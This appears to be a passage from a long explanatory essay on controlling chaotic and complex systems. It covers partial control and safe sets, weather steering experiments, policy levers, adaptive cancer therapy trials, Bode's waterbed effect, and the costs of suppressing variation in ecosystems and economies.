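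| Step | Position after the map | Disturbance | Control | Final position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.667 | +0.300 | −0.078 | 0.889 |
| 2 | −0.667 | +0.100 | +0.122 | −0.444 |
| 3 | 0.667 | −0.400 | +0.178 | 0.444 |
| 4 | 0.667 | +0.444 | −0.222 | 0.889 |

The control can be weaker than the disturbance because it doesn't have to cancel the disturbance. If the disturbance pushes the system up, the controller lets it go up and only adjusts where it lands. Returning the system to 0.444 after the fourth step would have required a push of 0.667, three times the limit. Ashby's law of requisite variety still holds because the controller allows variety in the outcome. At each step the disturbance usually determines which of two safe points the system reaches, so it contributes up to one bit of variety that the controller doesn't try to remove.

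Aguirre and colleagues proved that no strategy can guarantee survival if the maximum disturbance is more than twice the maximum control. A ratio of exactly two is possible only for particular strengths of control, such as 2/3, 2/9 and 2/27. In lopsided versions of the map, the largest tolerable disturbance exceeds the control by less, and sometimes by almost nothing.

They also found that some noise reduces the typical push the controller needs. Without noise, a controller using the same four points must push by the full 2/9 at every step, because the map always leaves the system midway between two of them. Random disturbances tend to carry it towards one or the other. The typical push is smallest when the maximum disturbance is 1.5 times the maximum control, where it is half what it would be without noise.

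Aguirre and colleagues say that their player has "influence" rather than "control", because the control is weaker than the noise and cannot determine the details of the path. In the terms used so far, however, the player has control at a coarse level, because it reliably achieves one outcome, staying inside the interval. Within the interval, the disturbances largely determine the path.

### Finding the safe set

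In 2008 Samuel Zambrano, Miguel Sanjuán and Yorke extended the idea beyond the tent map under the name *partial control*. It applies to systems that stretch and fold their possible states, as a baker kneads dough. The folding can bring distant states close together, so the controller can have a safe destination near wherever the disturbance sends the system.

In a more complicated system nobody can find the safe points by inspection, so Capeáns and colleagues use a procedure called the *sculpting algorithm*. The system's next state is

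$$q_{n+1} = f(q_n) + \xi_n + u_n$$

where $f$ is its own dynamics, $\xi_n$ is a disturbance of size at most $\xi_0$, and $u_n$ is a control of size at most $u_0$. The algorithm starts with the whole region $Q_0$ in which the system should remain. It deletes every state from which some permitted disturbance could carry the system too far away for the control to bring it back to the region. This leaves a smaller region $Q_1$. Some of the remaining states may have depended on being able to return to a state that the algorithm has just deleted, so it repeats the test with $Q_1$ as the target, and continues until nothing more disappears. What remains is the *safe set*. From any state in it, the controller can always return the system to the set, whatever the disturbance.

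For the tent map, with disturbances of up to 4/9 and controls of up to 2/9, the calculation is short enough to do by hand:

1. The starting region is the interval from −1 to 1. After the map has acted, the system must be between −7/9 and 7/9, because from anywhere else a full disturbance could carry it out of the controller's reach. This rules out the middle of the interval and both ends, leaving positions whose distance from zero is between 0.407 and 0.926.
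2. The target now has a hole in the middle, so the controller must also avoid being stranded there. Only four strips survive, each about 0.025 wide and centred on one of the points ±4/9 and ±8/9.
3. Every further pass cuts the strips to a third of their width, and they shrink towards the four safe points.

With a slightly stronger control of 0.25, the strips stop shrinking when they are about 0.028 wide, so the controller no longer has to hit exact points. With a control of 0.20, no strips remain, and no strategy can guarantee the system stays within bounds.

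Capeáns and colleagues report safe sets for several standard models. In most of these cases, the controls in the table are close to the smallest that work.

| Model | Largest disturbance | Largest control | Control ÷ disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hénon map, a standard two-variable example | 0.3 | 0.18 | 0.60 |
| Duffing oscillator, a driven spring | 0.08 | 0.0475 | 0.59 |
| Food chain of three species | 0.0114 | 0.0076 | 0.67 |
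| Lorenz's convection model, corrected at peaks of one variable | 0.080 | 0.055 | 0.69 |
| Lorenz's convection model, corrected at fixed intervals | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.67 |

The food chain consists of a resource, a consumer that eats it and a predator that eats the consumer. Without intervention, the predator population fluctuates chaotically until it goes extinct. The controller acts only when the predator population reaches a low point outside the safe set, and then adds or removes a few predators. In a simulation covering 50 low points, the predators survived and their numbers continued to fluctuate irregularly. Several safe values are often within reach, so a wildlife manager could add or remove predators, whichever was easier.

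Later work relaxes the requirement that the system begin in the safe set. *A new approach of the partial control method in chaotic systems* (2019) introduces a *safety function*, which gives, for each starting state, the smallest limit on control that keeps the system inside the region forever. *Beyond partial control* (2021) uses this function to bring a system from elsewhere in the region into the safe set, with larger corrections at first and small ones afterwards. In *Two-player Yorke's game of survival in chaotic transients* (Alfaro, Capeáns and Sanjuán, 2025), an opponent tries to expel the system, and the method finds which starting states guarantee a win for each player.

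The amount of computation grows quickly with the number of variables. For Lorenz's three variables, Capeáns and colleagues used a grid with 400 points in each direction, or 64 million in total. The same grid for six variables would have about 4,000 trillion points. *Beyond partial control* says that its technique extends easily to more dimensions. That may be true of the mathematics, but *From Basins to safe sets* (2026) still lists this extension as a major challenge. Neural networks can reduce the computation needed. *AI-Driven Control of Chaos* (2024) describes one that estimates safety functions, and *Controlling Transient Chaos in the Lorenz System with Machine Learning* (2025) applies such a network to Lorenz's model, using 2,000 points from the system's trajectory. However, an estimate lacks the guarantee that made the safe set appealing, and an error near the edge of the set could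 let the system escape.

### Viability theory

The safe set is closely related to an idea in *viability theory*, which the French mathematician Jean-Pierre Aubin developed from the 1980s for problems in economics, biology and engineering. Much of control theory looks for the best path to a target. Viability theory starts from a set of constraints $K$, such as a minimum fish stock and a minimum income for the fishing fleet, and looks for the states from which it is possible to go on satisfying them. These states form the *viability kernel*:

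$$\text{Viab}(K) = \{x \in K : \text{some choice of controls keeps the system in } K \text{ forever}\}$$

A system can satisfy every constraint now and still be outside the kernel. A car travelling at 30 metres per second needs about 56 metres to stop if its brakes can slow it by 8 metres per second each second. At 40 metres from a wall it is undamaged, but braking can no longer prevent a crash. Similarly, a position of 0.2 in the tent map is inside the permitted interval, but the map takes it to 1.4, and a push of 2/9 can't bring it back.

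The basic kernel assumes no disturbances. If the controller sees each disturbance before responding and must succeed against every permitted one, the kernel becomes the safe set of partial control. Capeáns and colleagues place their work in the tradition of *controlled set invariance* and acknowledge that the underlying idea is standard. Their contribution is to show that in chaotic systems the safe set can exist even when the control is weaker than the disturbance.

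In viability theory, the controller can usually choose among many paths that satisfy the constraints. The viability kernel excludes only the states from which the controller cannot guarantee that the system stays within them, so how much freedom remains depends on how the constraints are drawn. If the constraint set $K$ contains a single state, the controller can keep the system viable only by holding it still.

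### Steering a model of the weather

At its usual settings, Lorenz's convection model is permanently chaotic, and its trajectory traces a shape like a butterfly's wings. It circles one wing and switches to the other at irregular times. Miyoshi and Sun (2022), in *Control simulation experiment with Lorenz's butterfly attractor*, tried to keep it on one wing.

One run of the model stood in for the real atmosphere. The controller received only noisy measurements of this run, one every eight time steps. A full loop around a wing takes about 75 steps. After each measurement, the controller made three forecasts from slightly different estimates of the current state, typically looking four loops ahead. If any forecast switched wings, the controller used the difference between one that switched and one that did not to choose the direction of small pushes, which it applied at each step until the next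 measurement.

In the main tests, each push had a size of 0.05, compared with a typical measurement error of about 1.4, an error of 0.32 in the controller's estimate of the state, and the roughly 0.96 that the system would normally move in one step. These pushes kept the system on its wing for all 8,000 steps in 39 of 40 runs, while random pushes failed to keep it there. Without control, it would have switched wings dozens of times.

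Pushes could be too small or too large. Only 2 of the 40 runs succeeded with a size of 0.02, and only 21 with a size of 0.5. Miyoshi and Sun found that many small pushes failed to change the immediate forecast but were still essential, because their effects accumulated. Unnecessary pushes after false alarms did little harm when they were small, but large ones could upset a system that would have stayed on its wing anyway. Forecasts shorter than about two and a half loops rarely gave enough warning. On its wing, the controlled system moved only about 60% as far per step as usual, apparently because the pushes had drawn it towards more stable regions. It still followed no fixed path, but it lost some of its original range of behaviour.

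Later studies have improved the method and tried it on larger models. *Ensemble Kalman filter meets model predictive control in chaotic systems* (2024) calculates the pushes by optimisation. With forecasts of the same length, it kept the system on one wing using smaller pushes than Miyoshi and Sun had needed. It also worked with shorter forecasts, though it then needed larger pushes. In *Control simulation experiments of extreme events with the Lorenz-96 model*, Sun, Miyoshi and Richard (2023) used small pushes to prevent extreme events in a model with many variables arranged in a ring, even with incomplete observations.

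The evidence from realistic weather models is much less encouraging. *Data-driven Exploration of Tropical Cyclone's Controllability* (2025) notes that earlier experiments of this kind used toy models, and looks for ways to alter simulated tropical cyclones. It could not reliably find small perturbations that exploited chaos, even in tests where the forecasting model was a perfect copy of the simulated atmosphere, so model error can't explain the failure. In Lorenz's model the controller chooses a direction in only three dimensions, while a weather model has millions of variables. Useful perturbations may exist in a weather model but be impossible to find in time.

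Miyoshi and Sun hope this research might eventually make it possible to shift extreme rain away from places where it would cause a disaster. They call for great caution and for social, ethical and legal agreement before anyone tries it, because a change that helps one place could harm another.

### Models, measurements and delays

All these methods depend on knowing well how the system responds. To stabilise a simple cycle, experimenters only have to know how the system behaves near it, which they can learn from data. Partial control generally requires more. Das and Yorke (2015), in *Avoiding extremes using Partial Control*, say that it requires explicit knowledge of the map $f$. Aguirre and colleagues suggested that approximate positions for the safe points, perhaps estimated from past data, would be enough. In their own example, however, any error in placing the four points could be fatal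 at the theoretical limit, so a controller with approximate knowledge would need some strength in reserve.

The guarantee also depends on knowing the largest possible disturbance. If disturbances follow a bell curve whose standard deviation is a third of the assumed limit, about one in 370 will exceed that limit. The system may run for a long time before one of these pushes it out of the region, but it is no longer guaranteed to stay inside. Partial control suits a machine with known tolerances better than an economy, where the worst shock may be one nobody has seen before.

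Observations have to arrive while the errors are still small. In the logistic map, a controller that responds one year late has to correct a deviation of 0.019 instead of 0.01, which means changing $r$ by 0.19 instead of 0.10. Misreading the population by 0.002 leaves a deviation of about 0.004 the following year, even if the controller makes no other mistake. But continuous correction isn't always necessary. When Capeáns and colleagues corrected Lorenz's model at fixed intervals, safe sets appeared only for intervals of at least 1.2 time units, because the system took that long to stretch and fold its states. With longer intervals, disturbances had more time to grow and the controller needed stronger pushes.

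The controller must also act quickly once it has the information. *Partially controlling transient chaos in the Lorenz equations* (2016) assumes that a correction takes effect almost instantly compared with the system's own motion. A valve in a combustor might act nearly that fast, but a government usually cannot. If errors in an economy doubled every two months, and it took a year to collect the statistics and pass a law, each error would have grown 64-fold by the time the government acted.

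The Lucas critique also applies to safe sets in a society. If drivers learn that a traffic office always opens an extra lane when a road nears capacity, they may use that road more. A safe set calculated from their old behaviour would then be wrong.

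## Changing the conditions instead of choosing the outcome

Partial control depends on frequent measurements and quick corrections, and few governments could manage either. Governments can more easily change the conditions under which people act, such as laws, taxes and access to information, and let people decide how to respond. At best, this lets a government control the probability of an outcome. A new law might make civil war rarer, for example, without determining which years are peaceful.

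### A one-off push and a new rule

Suppose a country is always either at peace or in a civil war. Each year, a country at war has a 2% chance of moving to peace, and a country at peace has a 1% chance of falling into war. If $g_t$ is the probability of peace in year $t$, then

$$g_{t+1} = 0.99\,g_t + 0.02\,(1 - g_t) = 0.02 + 0.97\,g_t$$

Wherever it starts, this probability settles at 0.02/0.03, or 67%.

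A mediator who ends a war immediately raises the probability of peace from 0 to 1. But the equation multiplies any difference in that probability by 0.97 each year, and $0.97^{100}$ is about 0.048. After a century, the country is only about five percentage points more likely to be at peace than if the mediator had failed.

Alternatively, court reform might halve the 1% risk of a new war. The long-run share of peaceful years would then be 0.02/0.025, or 80%, as long as the reform stayed in force. The table compares the two actions in a country that starts at war.

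| Years later | Gain in chance of peace from ending the war | Gain from the reform |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 74 points | 0.4 points |
| 50 | 22 points | 5 points |
| 100 | 5 points | 10 points |
| 200 | 0.2 points | 13 points |

From about year 80, the reform adds more peace each year than ending the war does. However, ending the war adds an average of about 33 years of peace in total, and the reform takes more than 300 years to add as many. A one-off push can therefore be very valuable even though its effect fades. The reform also has to stay in place that long. If a later government repeals it, the remaining gain shrinks by 3% a year, just as the mediator's did, and even a reform that is never repealed may weaken if people learn to evade it.

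### How quickly the odds settle

The two yearly chances add up to 3%, and this sum determines how quickly the starting state stops mattering. If both chances were ten times as high, the long-run share of peaceful years would still be 67%, but the effect of ending a war would shrink by 97% within ten years.

San Miguel and colleagues rely on this kind of settling when they argue that odds are easier to control than trajectories. They describe conditions under which networks with many randomly changing parts settle exponentially fast. The controller can then respond more slowly than it would need to when keeping the system on a chosen trajectory. For example, a traffic office could adjust a toll once a month using a count of recent jams instead of the position of every car.

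Even when feedback is slow, judging whether a change worked requires enough events to count. A traffic office can observe about 20 weekday mornings a month, but there is only one history to observe for a country. If the yearly risk of a new civil war is 1%, a country has a 37% chance of getting through a century without one. If a reform halves that risk to 0.5%, the chance rises to 61%. A hundred years of peace would therefore be weak evidence that the reform had worked.

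The argument also fails for systems with several stable regimes, where a single well-timed intervention can matter far more than a better rule. Suppose a country at war had a 0.02% chance each year of moving to peace, and a country at peace had a 0.01% chance of moving to war, a hundred times lower than before. The long-run share of peace would still be 67%, but the country would take thousands of years to approach it. Ending a war would keep 97% of its effect after a century, while halving the risk of a new war would make almost no difference in that time to a country that was still fighting.

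San Miguel and colleagues suspect that social order is a system with at least two regimes, order and anarchy. They ask whether a controller could find settings under which only the desired regime remained, but they have no general method for finding them. Their main example of a field where control is already fairly well developed is epidemiology, where governments learned through bitter experience to use vaccination and limits on movement.

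### Guided self-organisation

The physicist Dirk Helbing, who worked with San Miguel on that research agenda, advocates an approach called *guided self-organisation*. The controller adjusts how neighbouring parts interact, so that a useful pattern forms without central direction.

Traffic lights are one of Helbing's best-developed examples. Conventional lights often follow a timetable based on typical traffic. In a scheme that Helbing designed with Stefan Lämmer, sensors at each junction detect approaching vehicles, and a local computer gives the green light to the direction where that should save the most waiting. Purely local choices can let a queue grow until it blocks the next junction, so a second rule takes over when a queue has waited too long. Lämmer and Helbing tested the scheme in a 2010 simulation of central Dresden, where it cut waiting by more than half for trams and buses, by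 about a third for pedestrians and by about a tenth for cars.

Junctions suit this method because sensors can count the cars, most people agree that less waiting is better, and engineers can see within days whether a rule works. Helbing and Balietti (2010), in *From Social Simulation to Integrative System Design*, include guided self-organisation among the possible uses of supercomputers in managing society. But they also note that societies are harder to model than physical systems, partly because important variables are often unknown and the rules by which people interact can change. The Dresden simulation is therefore weak evidence that the method would work on an economy.

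### Leverage points

A controller who can change only a few conditions has to decide which ones. In *Leverage Points* (1999), the environmental scientist Donella Meadows ranked twelve kinds of intervention by how much they can change a system. The weakest were changes to numbers such as tax rates, followed in increasing order by changes to the size of reserves, physical layout, the length of delays and the strength of feedback loops. Next came access to information, the rules, and the power to change the system's structure. The strongest involved the system's goals, the outlook from which those goals arise, and the ability to step outside any single outlook.

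Meadows thought people spend nearly all their effort adjusting numbers, which usually achieves least. She made an exception for numbers that control the strength of a feedback loop, such as interest rates. The yearly risk of civil war is also a number, but nobody can set it directly. A government would have to lower it by changing rules or institutions, which are much higher on her list of places to intervene.

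Meadows based the ranking on her experience building computer models and presented it as tentative. One of her examples is a group of identical houses, some with the electricity meter in the basement and others with it in the front hall, where residents could see it. The houses with the meter in the hall used 30% less electricity. She was retelling a story she had heard, so it illustrates her point but is weak evidence for it. The whole ranking would be hard to test because nobody can say how large a change in a system's goals is equivalent to a one-point change in a tax.

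*Steering a Complex Adaptive System* (2015) describes a search for "levers" in the Humber, an English region that hoped to become a centre for renewable energy. Local officials and companies drew a network of the factors they thought would affect a new industry based on plant materials. The researchers applied the driver-node method to this network and asked participants which factors anyone could change. This gave participants a useful starting point for discussing who could intervene and where, but the method doesn't show how to adjust a lever over time. The paper reports a better discussion, but no measured change in the region.

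### Changing the mix of a population

A controller might change who takes part instead of changing the rules. In *Evolution Management in a Complex Adaptive System*, Smith and Johnson (2004) tried this on a simulated population. They used a generalised version of a puzzle in which people decide each week whether to go to a popular bar, which is unpleasant if too many of them turn up.

Each simulated person, or agent, has two strategies. A strategy is a table that gives an action for every possible sequence of recent outcomes. In the main example, agents look at the last two outcomes, so there are four sequences and $2^4 = 16$ possible strategies. An agent uses whichever of its two strategies would have done better recently, and tosses a coin if they tie.

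Smith and Johnson kept a running total of the agents' combined actions, which could stand for something like a price. They used the number of agents with each pair of strategies to calculate a corridor in which this total would very probably stay. When the corridor led into a range they had labelled dangerous, they made a small change to the mix of strategies, and the new corridor bent away from that range. They called this *population engineering*. They only needed to know how many agents had each pair of strategies, not which agents had them.

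A controller can steer the total reliably only if the change to the population produces a drift much larger than the random spread. Smith and Johnson found that such a change makes the population less varied and less adaptable, because more agents have similar strategies and more have two copies of the same strategy and so can't switch. Similarly, a city's traffic would be easier to predict if more commuters drove regardless of the forecast. Population engineering can therefore reduce a system's variety even though the controller never tells any agent what to do.

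The evidence comes from a simple model in which the controller has an exact count of the strategies, something nobody has for a city or a market. Smith and Johnson still suggested uses ranging from aircraft wings to exchange rates. They also thought doctors might be able to steer a tumour towards a benign state by altering a small group of its malignant cells.

### Steering evolution

Tumours, bacteria and viruses evolve. Their mutations arise largely by chance, but conditions affect which mutations spread, and people can change those conditions. Farmers have done this for thousands of years by choosing which plants and animals breed. Chemists improve enzymes in a similar way, by making many variants of a gene, keeping the ones that work best and repeating the process.

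In *Steering and Controlling Evolution* (2023), Michael Lässig, Ville Mustonen and Armita Nourmohammad treat such interventions as a single control problem. The goal may be to produce a new function, such as a better enzyme, or to prevent an escape, such as the evolution of drug resistance. In either case, the controller has to weigh the benefits of intervening against the drawbacks.

They also distinguish feedback control, such as an immune system's response to an infection, from pre-emptive control, which acts on a forecast. Flu vaccination is partly pre-emptive because experts must choose the strains before the season begins, to give manufacturers the months they need to make the doses. Better predictions of evolution can make pre-emptive control more effective.

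### Adaptive cancer therapy

Doctors usually give a cancer drug at the highest dose that patients can tolerate and continue until the tumour grows again. This kills the drug-sensitive cells, so any resistant cells can multiply without competition. *Adaptive therapy* instead tries to contain the tumour by pausing treatment while many sensitive cells are still alive. Resistance often slows a cell's growth. According to *Adaptive cancer therapy*, the machinery that protects a cell from the drug takes up resources that the cell could have used to grow. When treatment stops, the sensitive cells should therefore outcompete the resistant ones, and the drug should work again when the tumour has regrown.

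The strength of the competition determines how well this works. In a simple model with $x_S$ sensitive cells, $x_R$ resistant cells and room for 10,000 in total, the resistant population changes at the rate

$$\dot{x}_R = r\,x_R\left(1 - \frac{x_R + \alpha\,x_S}{10{,}000}\right)$$

where $r$ is its maximum growth rate and $\alpha$ measures how strongly each sensitive cell holds back the resistant ones. Suppose there are 100 resistant cells and $\alpha$ is 2. With 6,000 sensitive cells, the bracket is −0.21, so the resistant population shrinks. If the drug cuts the sensitive cells to 1,000, the bracket becomes 0.79 and resistance spreads quickly. If $\alpha$ is only 1, the two values are 0.39 and 0.89. Keeping the sensitive cells alive then slows the spread of resistance by more than half but doesn't stop it.

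Zhang, Cunningham and colleagues (2022) used a model of this kind to design a trial at the Moffitt Cancer Center in Florida, reported in *Evolution-based mathematical models significantly prolong response to abiraterone*. The patients were men whose prostate cancer had spread and no longer responded to standard hormone treatment. Each took the drug abiraterone until his level of PSA, a blood protein that roughly indicates tumour size, had fallen by more than half. He then stopped taking it until his PSA returned to its original level. Doctors checked his PSA every four to six weeks.

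The researchers set the thresholds, but the timing of each cycle depended on how the patient's tumour responded. *Integrating evolutionary dynamics into treatment of metastatic castrate-resistant prostate cancer* reports that cycles in the first 11 patients lasted from three months to more than a year. On average, the men in the adaptive group took no abiraterone for 46% of their time in the trial.

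| | Adaptive therapy | Continuous treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 17 | 16 |
| Median time until the cancer progressed | 33.5 months | 14.3 months |
| Median survival | 58.5 months | 31.3 months |
| Still alive at the time of the report | 7 | 0 |

These are large differences, but the trial was not randomised. The researchers found the comparison group by searching hospital records for men who met the trial's criteria but had chosen continuous treatment. The two groups had similar PSA levels and tumour grades, but men who volunteer for an experimental schedule may differ in ways the records don't show. In *Response to Mistry* (2021), Zhang, Cunningham and colleagues accepted that their controls were imperfect, and said that favourable patient selection might explain why their patients did better than 546 men in an earlier trial of continuous abiraterone.

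The small numbers also leave a lot of uncertainty. Zhang and colleagues estimated that the death rate in the adaptive group was 41% of that in the comparison group, with a 95% confidence interval from 20% to 83%. They report a p-value below 0.001 for survival, but that interval would normally go with a p-value of about 0.01.

After the trial, Zhang and colleagues fitted their model to each patient's results. The competitive advantage of sensitive cells over resistant ones appeared to be two to three times larger than they had assumed. Their simulations also suggested that the men whose cancer progressed would have lived longer if they had stopped the drug as soon as their PSA had halved. The trial didn't test this prediction.

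### Randomised trials of pausing treatment

Pausing treatment doesn't always help. In SWOG 9346, an older randomised trial of men with advanced prostate cancer, the estimated death rate was 10% higher with intermittent hormone treatment than with continuous treatment. The 90% confidence interval ran from 1% lower to 23% higher, according to UroToday's *A Phase 2 Trial of ADT Interruption in Patients Responding Exceptionally* (2026). The trial therefore failed to show that intermittent treatment was about as good.

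Men in SWOG 9346 could pause treatment only after seven months, and only if their PSA had fallen to a very low level. Zhang and colleagues argue that such long first courses leave too few sensitive cells to hold back the resistant ones. The explanation is plausible, but it relies on the same kind of model they used to design their own trial.

Randomised trials of adaptive therapy itself could settle the matter. *ANZadapt*, a trial led by the Australian and New Zealand cancer research group ANZUP, compares pausing and restarting treatment with continuous treatment in advanced prostate cancer. The planned size is 168 people, according to WhichTrial's *Phase II Randomised Controlled Trial of Patient-specific Adaptive vs. Continuous Abiraterone*. In August 2026, ANZUP listed the trial as in follow-up, without results.

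A second randomised trial, ACTOv, adjusts the dose of a chemotherapy drug for ovarian cancer according to a blood marker. Clinical Trials Finder's *Adaptive ChemoTherapy for Ovarian Cancer* gives its size as 80 participants, and Cancer Research UK's *A trial looking at adaptive therapy with carboplatin chemotherapy* gives 30 November 2026 as the end of recruitment.

The A-DREAM trial, which reported in 2026, tested a single long break in treatment for men whose prostate cancer had responded unusually well. CancerNetwork's *ADT/ARPI Suspension Displays Feasibility in Responders With Metastatic HSPC* (2026) reports that 45 of 78 men, or 58%, were still off treatment after 18 months. Because all 78 had stopped treatment, we can't tell from this figure whether they did better or worse than they would have on continuous treatment.

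Adaptive therapy is also unlikely to suit every cancer. *Beyond Darwin*, a 2026 review, predicts that it will help most when doctors can monitor the response, drug-sensitive and resistant cells compete, and resistance puts cells at some disadvantage. Containing a cancer leaves many of its cells alive, and each can acquire new mutations.

The mathematician Robert Noble and his colleagues recommend almost the opposite approach. NDTV's *Cancer Breakthrough* says doctors would switch to a second drug while the tumour was still shrinking, to try to eliminate the remaining cells before they evolved resistance. The evidence for this approach also comes from mathematical models. Switching early seems most promising when a second drug can kill the cells that resist the first, while containment makes more sense when no such drug exists.

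## What is lost when variation is suppressed

Adaptive therapy spares drug-sensitive cancer cells because they hold back the resistant ones. Some ecologists and social scientists similarly argue that variation in forests, fisheries and whole societies is often useful even when it looks like a nuisance, so suppressing it will damage the system in the long run. Engineers have proved a version of this claim for simple feedback systems. The evidence about ecosystems comes largely from simulations, and the best-known evidence about societies comes from histories of failed plans.

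### The waterbed effect

In the 1940s Hendrik Bode, an engineer at Bell Labs, found that feedback usually can't reduce every disturbance at once. A car's active suspension, for example, might smooth out long undulations in a road but make the car shake more on cobbles. Let $|S(\omega)|$ be the factor by which feedback multiplies a disturbance of frequency $\omega$, so that 0.1 means a tenfold cut and 2 means a doubling. Emami-Naeini and de Roover (2019), in *Bode's Sensitivity Integral Constraints*, give Bode's result as

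$$\int_0^\infty \ln|S(\omega)|\,d\omega = 0$$

The logarithm is negative at frequencies where feedback reduces disturbances and positive where it amplifies them, and the two areas must cancel. Engineers call this the *waterbed effect* because pushing down one part of a waterbed raises another.

Suppose a controller cuts disturbances tenfold over a frequency band of width $W$. This contributes an area of $-W \ln 10$, or about $-2.3W$. If the amplification falls on a band five times as wide, the logarithm of the amplification factor must average 0.46 there, so the controller makes those disturbances about 1.6 times larger on average.

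| Width of the amplified band | Average amplification |
|---|---|
| $W$ | 10 times |
| $2W$ | 3.2 times |
| $5W$ | 1.6 times |
| $100W$ | 1.02 times |

In principle, a controller can keep the amplification at any one frequency arbitrarily small by spreading it over a wide enough range of frequencies. But it would have to respond accurately to very fast signals, which Emami-Naeini and de Roover say is rarely practical.

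The theorem applies to linear systems whose rules do not change over time. The system must be stable both with and without the controller, and the strength of the feedback must fall off at least as fast as the square of the frequency grows (the loop has at least two more poles than zeros). If the feedback falls off more slowly, the areas need not cancel. In one of Emami-Naeini and de Roover's examples, feedback reduces slow disturbances by a factor of 100 or more, and their formula implies that it never amplifies a disturbance by more than about 15%.

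Unstable systems are harder to control. If deviations grow at a rate $p$ without control, the integral must equal $\pi p$ instead of zero, so feedback has to amplify disturbances more than it reduces them. Suppose the tilt of a broom balanced on someone's hand grows at a rate of 3 per second without control, and the hand can respond only to frequencies below 10 radians per second, or about 1.6 cycles per second. To keep the broom upright, feedback has to amplify disturbances in that range by a factor of about 2.6 on average.

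Emami-Naeini and de Roover derive similar constraints for controllers that act at fixed intervals, as the manager of a fishery might do once a year. Yearly records contain no cycles shorter than two years, so the manager can't spread the amplification over ever faster ones. Suppose a lake receives an unpredictable shock $\varepsilon_n$ each year, and a manager who dislikes sudden changes arranges for 60% of last year's shock to carry over:

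$$x_n = \varepsilon_n + 0.6\,\varepsilon_{n-1}$$

The variance of the year-to-year change falls by 24%. But the variance of the yearly figure rises by 36%, and ten-year averages typically swing 56% further than before.

### Variation in lakes, fisheries and grassland

The best-known case against tight control of nature is *Command and control and the pathology of natural resource management*, by the ecologists C. S. Holling and Gary Meffe (1996). They argue that managers who reduce an ecosystem's natural variation also reduce its resilience, so the ecosystem may collapse after a shock it would once have survived. Their "Golden Rule" is that managers should keep the critical types and ranges of natural variation.

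Holling distinguished two meanings of resilience in a chapter of the National Academies' *Engineering Within Ecological Constraints* (1996). One is how quickly a system returns to normal after a small disturbance. The other is how large a disturbance it can absorb before it changes into a different kind of system. A ball in a steep, narrow valley returns quickly to the bottom after a nudge, but a moderate push can send it out of the valley. A manager who looks only at the speed of recovery could therefore think an ecosystem is safe when it is close to collapse.

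In *Allowing variance may enlarge the safe operating space for exploited ecosystems*, Carpenter, Brock and colleagues (2015) tested whether smoothing short-term fluctuations makes collapse more likely. They used computer models of a lake, a fishery and a rangeland, each of which can settle into a good state or a bad one. The *safe operating space* is the range of conditions in which the system is unlikely to cross a known threshold into the bad state.

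The lake model represents Lake Mendota in Wisconsin, where phosphorus feeds algae. The water stays clear if less than 1.47 grams of phosphorus per square metre enter each year, and the lake becomes permanently murky above 1.84 grams. Carpenter and colleagues simulated a sewage plant that adjusted its discharges to offset recent shocks. These adjustments reduced fluctuations with periods shorter than about six years but increased slower ones. The lake also left its clear state at a lower phosphorus load than it did without them.

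The other two models gave similar results. When managers smoothed the catch, the fish stock collapsed at a lower rate of harvesting. This was partly because smoothing slightly raised the average catch, but the stock also became more fragile in a version where managers smoothed only the environmental shocks. On the rangeland, grass normally declined gradually as ranchers added cattle. When managers damped short-term fluctuations in the grass, it collapsed at a lower density of cattle and woody plants took over. *Should I stay or should I go?* finds a similar trade-off between steadiness and safety in a model of human foragers.

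These results come from reducing short-term variance by moving it to longer timescales. Slow swings are more dangerous near a threshold because they keep the system under pressure for years at a time. When Carpenter and colleagues instead allowed more short-term and less long-term variation in the rangeland model, grass stayed abundant at every density of cattle they tried. The models are therefore weaker evidence against reducing total variation. A sewage plant that removed more phosphorus, for example, would lower the phosphorus load on the lake and make it safer.

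Carpenter and colleagues compare their findings to Bode's law but acknowledge that no equally complete theory exists for nonlinear systems such as these. They also cite a real case from the Goulburn–Broken catchment in Australia, where irrigation farmers became very good at coping with the markets and weather that affected their high-value crops. Meanwhile, salt built up in the groundwater until the whole region was near a critical threshold.

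Successful control can also be difficult to give up. *The Pathology of Command and Control* (Cox, 2016) describes how a steady supply attracts investment in farms, pulp mills and suburbs, whose owners then depend on the control and press for more of it when problems appear.

### Fire suppression

Forest managers have long known that putting out fires lets dead wood accumulate, which makes later fires harder to stop. *Fire suppression makes wildfires more severe and accentuates impacts of climate change* (Kreider, Higuera and colleagues, 2024) describes a more immediate effect called the *suppression bias*. Firefighters can put out mild fires much more easily than intense ones, so most of the burning that remains is intense.

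A simulation isolated this effect. It generated 1,000 ignitions, each with its own weather, and ran every one under five policies, from no suppression to the greatest practical effort. It repeated this with 40 sets of ignitions at each of 25 levels of dryness, for a total of 5 million fires, and then did the same for different amounts of fuel. No fire affected a later one, so fuel build-up could not explain the differences between policies.

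| | No suppression | Maximum suppression |
|---|---|---|
| Share of burned area from the largest 1% of fires | 4% | 91% |
| Time for burned area to double as the climate dries | 39 years | 14 years |
| Time for burned area to double as fuel increases | 94 years | 19 years |

Maximum fire suppression more than doubled the average proportion of a fire that burned at high severity. It raised average severity by as much as 102 years of drying would under a high-emissions climate scenario.

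However, suppression reduced the total area burned. If it cut that area by 80% and doubled the proportion that burned severely, the area of severe burning would still fall by 60%. The short doubling times also apply to a much smaller initial burned area. And the simulated fires spread through continuous fuel with no rivers or roads to stop them, so the unsuppressed fires were probably unrealistically large.

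*How Fire History, Fire Suppression Practices and Climate Change Affect Wildfire Regimes* simulates fires in Mediterranean landscapes. A strong policy of active suppression cut the burned area by up to about 89%, while another strategy cut it by only about 10%.

Kreider and colleagues also simulated a policy that focused on suppressing fierce fires and let most gentle ones burn. Compared with no suppression, it lowered the proportion of severe burning by 17% on average across the range of dryness. Suppression can therefore reduce severity, depending on which fires firefighters put out. They accept that letting gentle fires burn will not always be safe or practical, and would probably expose people to low levels of smoke more often.

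### Lost information

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that no central planner could run an economy well, because nobody can gather the necessary knowledge in one place. That knowledge is scattered among people who know, for example, that a certain machine is idle or that a ship is about to sail half empty. Much of it goes out of date before anyone could report it, and compiling it into statistics discards differences that matter.

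Hayek thought prices could do much to share knowledge that only a few people have. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises and thousands of manufacturers use less of it, although few of them know about the mine. A government that fixes the price to keep it steady removes this signal along with the variation.

In the 1960s the Polish economist Oskar Lange replied that computers could solve the planner's equations faster than markets could. This answers the objection that the equations are too hard to solve, but Hayek's main point was that the planner can't get the data to put in them. A farmer may not know how much water she could do without until she has to pay more for it, so she can't tell a planner beforehand.

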